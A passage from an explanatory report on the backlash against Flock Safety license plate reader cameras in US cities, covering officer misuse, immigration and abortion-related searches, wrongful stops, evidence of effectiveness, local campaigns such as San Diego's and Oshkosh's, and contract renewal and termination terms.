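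Some departments that did check for misuse found several cases at once. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after a new Flock feature flagged suspicious searches. Seven people at the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, were out of a job by the end of September, after allegations that included searching for acquaintances and running searches off duty. DeKalb County suspended eight officers. These agencies aren't a representative sample, because audits that find nothing rarely make the news. Tempe, Arizona, audited its searches every month and found no misuse. The real rate of misuse is probably well above one in 3,000, but nobody knows by how much.

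Georgia has far more entries in the database than any other state, perhaps more because of its laws than its officers' conduct. It is one of at least eight states that have made misuse of plate readers a crime, so a case there is more likely to end in an arrest that reporters can find. In Idaho, a sheriff who ran hundreds of searches for his wife's car told investigators he was testing the system's reliability. The attorney general brought no charges and said misuse was not a standalone crime in the state. In Deer Park, Texas, a detective received a 10-day suspension and no charges after running 165 searches unrelated to police work over seven months, according to ABC13's *New records reveal details of Deer Park PD officer's alleged Flock camera*.

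Officers also often enter vague reasons for their searches, which makes misuse hard to spot in the logs. In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained records of about 230,000 searches over two years through its lawsuit. Three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la," and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners who obtained the police logs told the Post that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and that less than 3% were linked to a criminal case. These figures don't show that the searches were improper, since a detective investigating a stolen car may well type "stolen."

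### Immigration searches and the Texas abortion case

Using plate readers to stalk someone breaks every department's rules. Officials disagreed more about searches that an agency had approved but that local residents or state law would not have allowed.

Immigration enforcement is the main example. The institute's database shows that local camera data was used for it in several ways, most often through ordinary network searches. Police in other states searched San Francisco's records more than 1.6 million times, and some of those searches were for immigration enforcement, which California law forbids. Outside agencies also searched the records of Twin Cities suburbs for civil immigration cases, although Minnesota law limits use of the data to criminal cases. In Kettering, Ohio, the police chief had promised that the cameras would not be used for immigration enforcement, but the log for January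 2026 contained 184 searches for that purpose.

Federal staff sometimes had direct access to plate data. An audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Customs and Border Protection had gained access to data there in violation of state law. In Richmond, Virginia, the administrator of the police system gave access to an analyst from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, who then ran immigration searches against department policy. A Louisville detective shared a Flock login with a Drug Enforcement Administration agent. Police in Sparks, Nevada, automatically received alerts from an Immigration and Customs Enforcement hot list for "immigration violation," even though their own policy barred using Flock for that purpose.

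Most of this evidence comes from the reasons officers typed for their searches. It is fairly good evidence that the searches happened, but it does not show how many people immigration agents found as a result. Searches labeled as immigration-related are a tiny share of the total (about one in 2,100 in Syracuse's log), though officers who knew such searches were forbidden had good reason to type something else.

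The purpose of the Texas abortion search is disputed. The case began when a man in Burleson, Texas, told officers he believed a woman had taken abortion pills. Johnson County authorities opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus," according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained and the Dallas Observer described. Within hours, officers had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras for her, logging the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." The system returned several hits in Dallas, where she later turned up.

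Flock called the reporting on the case "purposefully misleading" and cited the county's sheriff, who said that deputies were looking for a missing person, not a suspect, and that the woman was never under criminal investigation. No prosecutor charged her. EFF replied in part that the sheriff has since faced felony charges in an unrelated case, but those charges have little bearing on this one. Deputies may well have been worried about her health, but the records show a death investigation and a logged reason that begins with the abortion, which do not fit an ordinary missing-person search.

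Officials elsewhere may have cared less about the motive for the search than about how easy it was. An officer in one Texas county could search tens of thousands of cameras in other towns, including some in states where abortion is legal.

Other searches raised concerns about political surveillance. The institute's database cites an EFF finding that police ran hundreds of protest-related searches between December 2024 and October 2025. In Akron, Ohio, a police analyst and an officer tracked an activist who had criticized the department, giving "activist recording" as the reason. Deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, searched for one man's car more than 100 times, allegedly in retaliation for his complaint against one of them. Officers can also search some Flock cameras for people by typing a description. 404 Media found that these searches sometimes covered many hundreds of cameras and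 that some descriptions mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

### False alerts and wrongful stops

In two months, Los Angeles police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen, according to a city inspector general's audit described in The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. The error rate can't be calculated without the total number of alerts, and some of the errors may have come from an outdated list of stolen cars rather than misread plates.

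Flock claims fewer than nine errors per million alerts. At that rate, the 161 errors would require about 18 million alerts in two months, or nearly 300,000 a day in one city, which is not plausible. Flock's figure leaves out unreported errors, and it may also leave out alerts from an outdated list. To learn its own error rate, a city would have to check a sample of its alerts.

The institute's database contains at least 23 entries for errors, and misread plates are only one cause. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2. Officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Morristown, Tennessee, a camera read the letter O as a zero, and police drew guns on a couple whose three-year-old granddaughter was in the car. Officers are supposed to check the plate by eye before a stop, which should catch such misreadings.

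That check does nothing when the hot list is wrong. Officers in three places in Colorado mistakenly put innocent drivers' plates on a hot list. The cameras read the plates correctly every time, and police pulled each driver over repeatedly.

The longest jail stays followed a different mistake, in which police used the records to link the wrong car or driver to a crime. A doctoral student in Atlanta spent 30 days in jail after police misidentified him as a suspect in a road rage shooting. In San Diego, officers confused an innocent driver's car with one at the scene of an attempted carjacking, and the driver spent nearly a month in jail. Another driver, in Volusia County, Florida, was jailed for 13 days after a similar error. An error rate for alerts may not include these cases, because the mistake came later, when an officer interpreted the picture. Police made such mistakes long before plate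 readers existed, but a search that returns every similar car in the area gives them more opportunities for error.

Plymouth, Minnesota, had to deal publicly with one of these stops. In *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped*, car journalist Feder (2026) writes that police tracked him with Flock cameras for days before four squad cars boxed him and his wife in on June 28. The institute attributes the stop to a misread plate on a Range Rover test car, and lists a similar police stop of another car journalist in Nebraska.

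When the council took up its contract in September, the police chief presented crimes that the cameras had helped solve. The chief had also prepared a slide on Feder's stop in case it came up, and somebody asked about it. The department had already stopped sharing data with about 36 neighboring agencies because of immigration searches in counties farther north. The council voted 6 to 1 to cancel the contract. Mayor Jeff Wosje, who cast the only vote against canceling, said he was weighing residents' safety against "the bad PR that Flock has."

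### What the cameras solve

Flock says its cameras helped close about a million police investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year, according to Gioino's *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026). Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has described the same million as investigations that Flock helped support, which could include cases that were never solved.

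A million investigations a year across about 120,000 cameras is roughly eight per camera. At $2,500 to $3,000 a camera, a city would pay a little over $300 per investigation. That is very little to pay for solving a case, but the money is wasted if detectives would have solved it without the camera.

Police chiefs and sheriffs are mostly convinced that plate readers make a difference in solving crimes. Sheriff Brian Hawthorne of Chambers County, Texas, ranks them with DNA and fingerprints and plans to add more, Hartmann reports in *Chambers County sheriff defends Flock cameras, plans to add more* (2026). Police in Katy, Texas, credit Flock with helping them solve hundreds of crimes a year, according to KEDT's *Former Katy officer faces charges after allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026). The department was also answering questions about the former officer, who allegedly used the system to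 track an ex-wife. In Shively, the police chief said "There are tons of stats that show it works" at the same news conference where he announced the arrest of the officer with the 2,048 searches.

Single cases can be persuasive. Langley describes how Flock helped police stop the abductor of an 11-year-old girl in Tennessee. When a child is missing and officers have little besides a plate number, a camera that finds the car within minutes may do what no other method could, and skeptics have no good reason to deny this. But a city also has to consider how many of its cases are like that one.

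A count of assisted cases doesn't show how many more crimes police solved because of plate readers. Suppose a department solves 100 of its 400 car thefts in a year and uses plate readers in 60 of those 100. It will report 60 assisted cases, however many of them detectives would have solved without the readers. If they would have solved 50 anyway, from witnesses, store cameras or phone records, the readers added ten solved cases and raised the share of thefts solved from 22.5% to 25%. If they would have solved none, the readers added 60 and raised the share from 10% to 25%.

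The number of assisted cases also rises as more detectives make searching a habit, even if the number of solved cases stays flat. A search takes seconds and costs nothing extra, so a sensible detective runs one in almost every case involving a car.

Comparing crime before and after the cameras went up is also weak evidence of their effect. Cities often buy cameras after a year of unusually high crime, and crime tends to return to a more normal level the next year with or without them. A fair test needs a comparison with similar places that had no cameras over the same period.

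Criminologists have run such tests, though not on a network like Flock's. In 2011 Cynthia Lum of George Mason University and colleagues published a randomized experiment in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions. Patrol cars with plate readers visited a random half of 30 crime hot spots. Neither overall crime nor vehicle crime fell detectably there compared with the other half. The result is a reason to doubt broad claims about deterrence, but it doesn't settle the current argument, because the experiment used a small number of readers on patrol cars and didn't measure whether detectives solved more crimes.

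The cancellations could now provide better evidence. Flock predicts that cases will take longer to solve in cities that remove their cameras. Researchers could check this by comparing the share of crimes solved in those cities and in similar cities that kept their cameras. They would need to account for neighboring cameras that still record many of the same cars, and for the possibility that police in the cities that canceled had relied on the system least.

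### Which findings officials cited

A second list from the Institute for Justice (2026) records why local governments canceled their plate reader programs. Some were reacting to a local case. Chesterton, Indiana, voted unanimously to end its program after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal. Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6 to 1 to end its program after a woman sued over a false arrest that began with a Flock photo. In Newburgh, New York, residents and council members worried about federal agents gathering data.

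More often, though, officials cited residents' concerns about privacy, or misuse somewhere else. Sterling, Illinois, ended its contract because of growing misuse nationwide, and the Milwaukee County board removed cameras from its parks for a similar reason. Tempe switched its cameras off even though it had a clean record and its police department found them useful. "But the risk of misuse is too great," Mayor Corey Woods said. That reasoning applies regardless of how many officers have abused the system so far, but it depends on how useful the cameras are, which neither Tempe nor anyone else had measured well.

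Supporters of the cameras can fairly object that a city should not give up a working tool because an officer in another state misused the same technology. The objection is weaker where a city shares its records, since officers elsewhere may be searching them.

Some police leaders questioned the cameras' value. The sheriff's office in Madison County, Georgia, decided that the program's costs outweighed its benefits. The police chief in Adrian, Michigan, thought the money would be better spent elsewhere, and Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut." These opinions are no more rigorous than those of the chiefs who compare plate readers to DNA, but they suggest that the benefit varies a great deal from place to place. A sparsely populated county with a few cameras may get very little from them.

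The benefit to a city also depends on whether neighboring governments use the readers. Richmond's mayor announced in October that the city would let its contract expire in July 2027, calling the system "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

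## Public pressure on councils, police chiefs and sheriffs

Officials who drop their plate readers usually cite residents' concerns. Officials in Sherman, Texas, said they had "heard feedback from the citizens of Sherman." Milton, Massachusetts, voted against the readers after weeks of pushback, and police in nearby Wilmington cited "privacy concerns expressed in our community," according to the Institute for Justice. Some campaigns that began with a few worried residents won a council majority in a few weeks, while others took several years.

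### From a conversation to a council vote

DeFlock began as a camera map and has grown into a national organization whose local groups mostly run themselves. In Carrollton, a Dallas suburb, members of one group talk to residents and circulate a petition. Hannah Foust, a member, told KERA News that most of the people they meet don't know the cameras exist (*Carrollton residents call for removal of Flock license plate readers*, 2026). Denton, farther north, has its own DeFlock website and a petition that had nearly 500 signatures by mid-August, according to KERA News (*A look at Flock police cameras in Denton*, 2026).

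Wylie, another Dallas suburb, shows that a campaign may need little support when the city's contract is about to expire. Austin Gregory founded DeFlock Wylie and collected more than 700 signatures in a city of roughly 60,000 people. Gregory told the council that Wylie lost control of its data once other agencies had it, and that nobody could limit this while the city exchanged records with them. Mayor Matthew Porter worried that new laws could make the system less useful while the city was still paying for it, according to KERA News' *Wylie is getting 'DeFlocked'* (2026). On August 25, 2026, the council voted unanimously to end the program. The six cameras cost $27,000 a year, and the contract was due to expire in October anyway, according to FOX 4's *Wylie becomes latest North Texas city to end Flock camera use*.

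Most campaigns center on the council meeting. In Liberty Hill, near Austin, every seat in the chamber was taken when plate readers came up in late August, Bitonel (2026) reported in *Flock cameras*. Two weeks later the council voted unanimously to cancel its Flock contract, according to Lopez (2026) in *Liberty Hill City Council votes to end Flock contract*. The ACLU recommends attending meetings, writing letters to the editor and tagging officials on social media. Langley, Flock's chief executive, also tells people to take their concerns to their city council. By the week of the August meeting in Liberty Hill, more than 25,000 people had registered for DeFlock's national week of protests and information sessions, organizers told Anderson (2026) in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*.

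Officials do not always listen. When residents of Madison County, North Carolina, tried to discuss the cameras at a county meeting, Commissioner Michael Garrison told them, "You will not speak on Flock tonight," according to Deceleration's *The Fight Against Surveillance Cameras Is a Struggle for Democracy*.

### San Diego: ten years and two camera systems

San Diego's campaigners had already defeated one camera system. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its Sustainability Department promoted as a way to monitor traffic and find free parking. Police did not realize for more than a year that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 detectives began using the footage to solve crimes. Civil rights groups, privacy advocates and technology experts formed the TRUST SD Coalition in response, and by late summer 2020 the whole system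 was off. The Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans, a coalition member that works with immigrants and refugees, recounts this history in *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reprint of a San Diego Union-Tribune article.

The coalition then lost for three years. In 2023 the council approved 500 new streetlight cameras with Flock plate readers, and it renewed its approval several times, most recently in June 2026. But the city's surveillance ordinance requires public notice and council approval for surveillance technology. Under the ordinance, the council also reviews each technology every year and can withdraw its authorization, so the coalition could try again at the next annual review after each defeat.

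Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly supported the cameras, called for their removal on October 13. Whitburn argued that the cameras frightened people. Many residents worried that immigration agents were using them, and parents feared what might happen on the way to school. The switch gave opponents a majority on the nine-member council (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). On October 21, the council's budget committee voted unanimously to cancel the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*).

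The full council still had to agree, and Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Gloria firmly supported the cameras and said that month that limiting them amounted to "making life easier for criminals."

On November 12, news broke that San Diego police had used license plate readers to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department's internal affairs unit had run the searches while investigating the officer, though some coverage suggested that the officer had misused the cameras. A police spokesperson said the unit had used plate readers in six misconduct investigations and that department policy allowed it, according to NBC 7 San Diego.

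The department's defense probably made things worse, because the department said its rules allowed police to track a crime victim in a personnel case. A council can ask for better enforcement when an officer breaks the rules, but enforcement doesn't prevent conduct that the rules allow.

Councilmembers Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, who had both voted for the cameras in 2025, withdrew their support. Campillo still considered plate readers a proven tool but said support had "never been unconditional." With Campillo, opponents had six votes, enough to override a veto. The next day Mayor Todd Gloria promised not to use his veto, saying that Flock and the city's use of the technology had "clearly lost public trust," according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reprint from the public broadcaster KPBS. The council president moved the annual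 review forward from December to the following Monday.

The San Diego City Council heard several hours of testimony on November 16, almost all of it against the cameras. McWhinney (2026) reports in *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* that speakers dressed as Luke Skywalker, Princess Leia and a plate reader. The council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to withdraw authorization for the plate readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to end the streetlight camera program, but it kept dozens of other police surveillance technologies.

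By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. Police can keep records they already saved as evidence, and the city is working with Flock to delete the rest. According to Ludy (2026), in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*, the company that supplied the camera hardware will take it down for free by February 1.

Opponents of the program already had a majority a month before the scandal broke. The scandal gave them enough votes to override a veto and brought the decision forward by a few weeks. Without it, Gloria might well have vetoed the cancellation and kept the cameras.

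### Austin: no vote at all

Austin's campaign succeeded without a council vote. The city suspended an earlier plate reader program in 2020 and later agreed to a trial, which began in March 2024 with 40 fixed Flock cameras. According to the City of Austin's audit, police had to delete the data after seven days, and the council would decide whether to continue the program when the trial ended.

The audit credited the trial with dozens of arrests. According to EFF, it also found that more than 20% of searches lacked proper documentation and that the contract's wording allowed data to be kept longer than the council had ordered. More than 30 community groups organized against renewal.

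On June 3, 2025, two days before the scheduled vote, dozens of opponents came to City Hall. Two council members openly opposed the program and two more had reservations, partly because of rising immigration arrests, according to Austin Monitor's *Council divided on reader program* (2025). That afternoon's discussion led City Manager T.C. Broadnax to take the item off the agenda. Kevin Welch, an organizer with EFF-Austin, a local group allied with EFF, said, "As late as Monday, it didn't look like we had the votes."

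Broadnax, the city manager, expressed confidence in the police and wanted more time to answer the council's questions, according to Community Impact's *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback* (2025). He had not turned against the cameras, but the trial's authorization ran out on June 30. The program lapsed without a vote by the council, which might have approved the cameras under pressure from police.

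That also made the victory less secure, because the council would have no earlier decision to reverse if it wanted plate readers back. The last Flock camera came down late in 2025, but the state police have since installed their own plate readers in Austin, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DPS installs license plate readers in Austin*. City police also kept access to some data from other cities, KEDT (2026) reported. After police detained three teenagers in May 2026 on suspicion of shooting four people across the city over a weekend, Mayor Kirk Watson called for plate readers to return, because police believed they could have found the suspects sooner with them, according to Axios' *Austin mayor backs license plate readers after shootings* (2026).

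### Oshkosh: approved on Tuesday, canceled on Wednesday

Oshkosh, Wisconsin, had 26 Flock cameras when the contract came up for renewal on March 31, 2026. After three hours of debate, the council voted 4 to 3 to wait three weeks, according to WIXX (2026). On April 21, after more than two hours of further comment and discussion, it voted 5 to 2 to renew the contract, WTAQ (2026) reported.

The next morning police learned that Flock's representatives had given the council false information about what the system could do. The dispute was over a map that shows which cameras a particular vehicle passes most often. Anyone with such a map could work out a driver's routine, which is what critics of plate readers fear. Flock's communications chief, Josh Thomas, confirmed that the tool existed, according to NBC 26's *Oshkosh rescinds Flock Safety contract after heatmap tracking concerns*.

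The Oshkosh council called a special meeting for 6 p.m. that day. About an hour later, with about 30 residents present, it voted unanimously to cancel its Flock contract. Council Member Brad Spanbauer said, "Last night's decision was the wrong one," according to NBC 26's *False statements prompt Oshkosh council to cancel Flock contract*. Mayor Matt Mugerauer, who had opposed the delay in March, said of the company, "if you give bad information, then I just don't want to work with you," according to ACLU of Maine's *Flock Safety credibility lost as it repeatedly lies to city councils*.

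Flock said activists had "misinterpreted and weaponized" its statements and that it should have had a chance to clarify them first, Duke FM reported. But city staff recommended canceling after the police department, which still wanted plate readers, raised the problem itself, and activists had not called the special meeting.

Five hours of debate over two meetings had not changed the majority's mind about privacy, but they had put the company's account of its product on the public record, where someone could check it. For campaigners, a precise question to the vendor may therefore be more useful than another speech. Duke FM reports that the police have since begun looking for a different supplier and that residents have asked the city to pass an ordinance before it signs another contract.

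### Left and right

In August 2026 two Arizona municipalities announced that they were giving up Flock cameras. Tempe is a university city that votes Democratic, and Cave Creek is a small, mostly Republican town. Tempe's mayor, Corey Woods, said the city had to provide public safety "in a way that maintains the trust of our community" (Stieber, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*, 2026). Lago Vista, Texas, which Donald Trump carried by 20 points in 2024, also gave up the cameras that month in a unanimous vote (Axios, *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026).

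Stanley, the ACLU analyst, told Anderson that the opposition included the left, centrists and both mainstream and MAGA Republicans, and that he had seen nothing like it in more than 20 years of privacy work. In Wisconsin, McCray Jones, a policy analyst at the state ACLU, described a similar mix of students, progressives and conservatives. The Dane County board voted 32 to 1 to stop paying for the sheriff's cameras.

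The alliance works because the same record can worry people for opposite reasons. McCray Jones points out that a car's history can show that its owner visited an abortion clinic or regularly goes to a gun range. Immigrant groups fear that local data will reach deportation agents. For gun owners, the ACLU's guide cites a federal agency that used plate readers to identify people at a gun show. Constable John Shirley of Hood County, Texas, where commissioners voted to remove the cameras, wrote on Facebook that "permanent, warrantless tracking doesn't belong in a free society."

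These groups agree more on removing the cameras than on what should happen next. When Flock announced new privacy features in August, DeFlock replied on X, "No guardrails. No regulations." The ACLU also wants the cameras gone, but its guide offers contract language for places where opponents can't get them removed. Matthew Cavedon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects plate readers to remain part of policing and would require a warrant to search past records.

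Councils can use those differences by turning to another vendor. In May 2026 the council in Asheville, North Carolina, passed a resolution affirming civil liberties, and one member told residents that the city might cut its 11 Flock cameras to one. At the same meeting, the council voted 6 to 1 to accept a federal grant for a police surveillance center and seek a contract with Flock's competitor Axon. Residents who had waited hours to speak chanted "Shame!", according to Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding*. Denver replaced Flock with Axon after a backlash and adopted new rules on data retention and on sharing data with federal authorities. A campaign aimed only at Flock has no good argument against such a switch. Terrance Huff, a DeFlock organizer in Butler County, Ohio, avoids this problem by opposing plate readers from any company, according to WYSU's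 *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026).

### Chiefs and sheriffs who did not wait for a vote

Many programs ended without a vote by an elected body. The Institute for Justice lists 30 cancellations from October 1 to 22, 2026. Police chiefs or sheriffs' offices made at least eight of those decisions, and mayors made two.

The chiefs mostly talked about trust. In Martinsville, Virginia, the chief said "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system." Police in Tewksbury, Massachusetts, concluded that the technology lacked the community support it needed. The chief in Arvada, Colorado, said that maintaining public trust was part of the department's job. In these statements, none of them called the cameras useless. Departments depend on residents to report crimes and talk to detectives, so a chief can believe that plate readers work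 and still decide that they lose the department too much goodwill.

Some chiefs had also risked their own credibility. Chief Kenneth Fitzgerald of Bellingham, Massachusetts, had told the public that the town's cameras only read license plates. During a criminal investigation, officials learned that the cameras also allowed searches by typed description. Fitzgerald ended the program that month. In Menasha, Wisconsin, the chief told the council that Flock's conduct in other places had greatly reduced the chief's trust in the company, and the council voted 7 to 1 to stop funding it.

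Most police chiefs are appointed and work for a mayor or city manager who needs the council's support, so residents can put pressure on a chief by persuading a few council members. A chief who expects to lose a vote on the cameras has good reason to turn them off first, since this avoids a public defeat and may protect other parts of the budget. But a later chief could turn them back on just as easily if the contract and funding are still in place.

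Sheriffs answer to voters across their county. After cutting ties with Flock, the sheriff of Clark County, Wisconsin, explained, "I heard the concerns expressed by Clark County residents." The sheriff's office in Nelson County, Virginia, said it had weighed the cameras' benefits against the concerns of "the citizens we are sworn to protect." In Dutchess County, New York, the sheriff and the district attorney, who is also elected, shut down their system after weeks of opposition.

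Sheriffs are elected, and those statements sound like a politician's. But being elected rather than appointed also protects a sheriff who disagrees with campaigners. A crowd at a city council meeting may include few of the voters a sheriff needs, and the next election may be years away. Sheriff Hawthorne of Chambers County, Texas, who plans to add cameras, can wait out a protest that would worry an appointed chief.

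On August 26, 2026, the city council in St. Paul, Minnesota, unanimously passed a resolution asking the city and Ramsey County to end their Flock contracts. Later that day the mayor and the police chief announced that the city would remove its two cameras. The county sheriff's office kept several of its own running in the city, according to MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026). The council had no authority over the sheriff's cameras, but county boards have more say. In Monterey County, California, the supervisors rejected the sheriff's new Flock contract in September and ordered the cameras removed.

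Cavedon discussed this division of authority on the Ash Center's *Terms of Engagement*, a podcast from the Harvard Kennedy School. With so many agencies involved, residents may not know whom to complain to, but campaigners who fail with one official can try another, including at the next sheriff's election.

### Councils that kept their cameras

Claudia Zapata, a council member in Kyle, a city south of Austin, said outside agencies had searched the city's data more than 1.5 million times in under three months. The council still voted 6 to 1 in September 2026 to keep its 47 cameras and two drones, which cost $420,000 a year, according to Bitonel (2026) in *Kyle voters could decide future of Flock cameras*. In a nonbinding vote that month, all but three Dallas council members rejected a proposal to defund the cameras, Cardona (2026) reported in *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support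 for keeping Flock cameras*. Dunwoody, Georgia, has also kept its cameras, according to Lee (2026) in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*.

Supporters of the cameras often argue that councils elsewhere gave in to a loud minority. Langley went further in a December 2025 email to police customers, writing that Flock and the police were "under coordinated attack" by the same activist groups that want to "defund the police" and "normalize lawlessness." Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, disagreed in a written reply, describing local citizens' questions to their police and elected leaders as "democracy in action," Stanley reported. Langley also called DeFlock "terroristic" but later backed down, according to Cavedon.

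Langley's description of the critics does not fit a movement that includes a Texas constable and the Cato Institute. But the narrower complaint that speakers at council meetings don't represent the city has some force. They usually feel more strongly than their neighbors, and some live elsewhere. The several dozen speakers in St. Paul came from across the Twin Cities. League City's advisory vote, described earlier, provides a rough check. A 54% majority wanted the cameras gone, but the city was far more divided than San Diego's hearing would suggest. Few other cities have asked their voters, and a council can't tell from testimony and a petition alone how many residents agree.

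The minority argument also applies to the original purchases. Where cameras were installed without a public vote, the residents who later objected were often the first members of the public to give an opinion. On the Harvard podcast, Stephen Richer, a former elected county recorder in Arizona, said the backlash showed that democracy was working, because reporters had informed the public and some governments had responded. The political scientist Archon Fung mostly agreed but doubted that local control would work. If Austin forbids a search, he said, an officer there can ask a colleague in Fort Worth to run it.

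### Blocked and damaged cameras

Some opponents have damaged the cameras. Anderson's review of local news reports for NPR found vandalism of Flock cameras in at least 36 states by August 2026. Nobody has published a reliable count of the damaged cameras, and most of the network is presumably untouched. Langley says that people who encourage the destruction on social media are not telling others that it is a felony.

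Other protesters block a camera's view without damaging it. Brady O'Rourke, who objected to paying taxes to be watched, stood at an intersection in Crystal, Minnesota, a few times a week and held a sign in front of a Flock camera. In September, after residents had raised privacy concerns, Crystal's police announced that they would end their involvement with Flock entirely.

There is little evidence that vandalism persuades officials. Of the 30 cancellations in October on the Institute for Justice's list, only the entry for Greenport, New York, mentions vandalism. The village also cited intense public debate, and a police sergeant said the cameras didn't fit the department's needs. In Bandera, a Texas town of about 900 people, vandals damaged some of the eight cameras before the council voted 3 to 2 to cancel. But residents had been complaining for months, according to 404 Media's *After Town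 Bans Flock, Councilmember Crashes Out, Proposes Internet and Phone Ban*, so it is hard to say whether the damage affected the vote. On the day in late July that someone cut down two cameras in Hamilton, Ohio, the city issued a statement defending the technology and said it would keep using it.

Opponents of the cameras disagree about damaging them. Commenters on local news posts often cheer it on, and one wrote, "Not all heroes wear capes." DeFlock's organizers planned their week of action around legal protest. Cavedon thinks destroying cameras is more likely to cause a backlash, and advises people to file records requests and go to town meetings instead.

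## Contracts and budgets: expiry dates, funding and termination clauses

A local government can stop a plate reader contract before the cameras go up, at the end of a trial, at renewal or in the middle of the term. Leaving mid-term is usually the hardest, because the government has promised to pay for the remaining months. Even so, the Institute for Justice classes 21 of the 30 cancellations on its list for October 2026 as early terminations, seven as nonrenewals and two as defunding. It uses the first label loosely, applying it even to Monmouth, Illinois, where the police chief only said he would not renew.

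### What a Flock agreement allows

Monroe, Washington, signed a two-year agreement with Flock Safety in March 2025 for 22 cameras. The city pays $66,000 a year, plus about $7,800 for installation. The term starts when Flock has installed the first camera and confirmed that it works, so a resident who wants to know when the contract ends would need to ask for the installation date as well as the contract.

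Unless Monroe gives notice at least 30 days before the agreement ends, it renews for another 24 months and commits the city to a further $132,000 at current prices. Flock can raise the price for the next term with 60 days' notice, which could leave the city 30 days to consider the new price, put the matter on a council agenda and send notice.

Monroe can end its contract early on the same two grounds as Bellevue, a breach by Flock or a lack of appropriated money, but it is entitled to a refund only for a breach. Monroe pays for each year in advance, so if the council cut the funding a month after paying, the city would owe no penalty but might not get back the $60,500 it had paid for the other eleven months.

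Flock can also end the agreement if the city or its agents become the subject of an indictment, a scandal or something similar that would damage Flock's reputation. The city has no matching right to end it over a scandal at Flock.

Monroe owns its data and licenses it to Flock on much the same terms as Bellevue. Its agreement also includes the sentence "Flock does not own and shall not sell Customer Data." By February 2026 Flock had dropped that sentence from its standard terms, one of at least four changes in seven months that Stanley identified. In August the company restored a promise not to sell data. Haley wrote that the new terms also treat unauthorized sharing of a customer's data as a breach on its face, which could help a city in Pflugerville's position end its contract early.

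It is unclear whether the August changes apply to Monroe, because they exclude standalone agreements. The city accepts Flock's online terms in its order form, but a full agreement follows in the same document.

Some customers have clearer wording. Fort Bend County (2024), in Texas, can terminate at any time without penalty if it "fails to budget sufficient funds," which plainly covers a council that deliberately deletes the item. Monroe's wording, which depends on the "availability of funds appropriated," gives a vendor slightly more room to dispute a termination.

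### Before the cameras go up

It is easiest for a local government to drop license plate readers before it signs a contract. The village board in McFarland, Wisconsin, had put money for Flock cameras in its 2026 budget. WisPolitics (2026) reported that after Dane County and nearby Monona gave up their cameras, McFarland's police department dropped the purchase and began looking for other uses for the money. The department could do this without giving Flock notice or asking the board for another vote.

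Once a city has signed a contract, it can owe money even if it has no cameras. Flock billed Monroe for the first year at signing, and Mountlake Terrace owed $27,000 although it never installed a camera.

Other governments have pulled out late anyway. Hillsborough, North Carolina, voted to cancel while installation was under way, and aldermen in Weston, Missouri, canceled their contract in time to stop installation, according to the Institute for Justice. Salem, Illinois, canceled after a change in contract terms worried the mayor.

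### At the end of a trial

Trials vary in their terms. A free trial has no fee to dispute, and often no elected body has approved it, so the official who started it can end it. The sheriff of Oceana County, Michigan, ended a 90-day trial after one week. In West St. Paul, Minnesota, the city manager canceled a trial contract. But the trial in Wellesley, Massachusetts, was as long as Monroe's ordinary contract, and the town left it about a year early.

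A trial can help opponents because supporters may have to ask for an extension. Austin's program lapsed because its council never voted on an extension, and Charlottesville, Virginia, let a one-year pilot run out in December 2025. But not all pilots end automatically. Mountain View was still calling its cameras a pilot program when the council voted to terminate the contract. It helps campaigners to find out early whether a trial has an end date or will continue until someone stops it.

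### At renewal

Tompkins County, in upstate New York, paid for its sheriff's fixed cameras with a state grant to reduce gun violence. The county invited a Flock representative to an October 2025 meeting of its legislature, where 11 residents raised concerns about privacy and data and two spoke in favor of the technology (Tompkins County, 2025). The legislature accepted the grant for another year after extensive debate, according to WSKG's *Tompkins County Legislature accepts funds for AI license plate readers* (2025). The grant also covered other gun violence prevention work, so rejecting it to block the cameras would have put the rest of the money at risk.

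The county's contract would renew automatically on May 28, 2026. On April 7 the legislature told its administrator and attorney to draft a termination resolution that protected the grant. Three members opposed the idea, and some argued that the cameras had made high-crime areas safer. The resolution passed 12 to 1 a week later, according to Tompkins County's *Highlights of the 4/7/26 and 4/14/26 Legislature meetings* (2026). If the county had to give 30 days' notice, as Monroe does, the vote came two weeks before the notice was due.

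The sheriff and the Ithaca police chief reapplied for the grant without Flock. The county had ended one contract, but Sheriff Derek Osborne told legislators that his department still had plate readers in its patrol cars and was considering mobile surveillance trailers at more than $70,000 each, according to WSKG's *Tompkins County votes to end use of automatic license plate readers* (2026).

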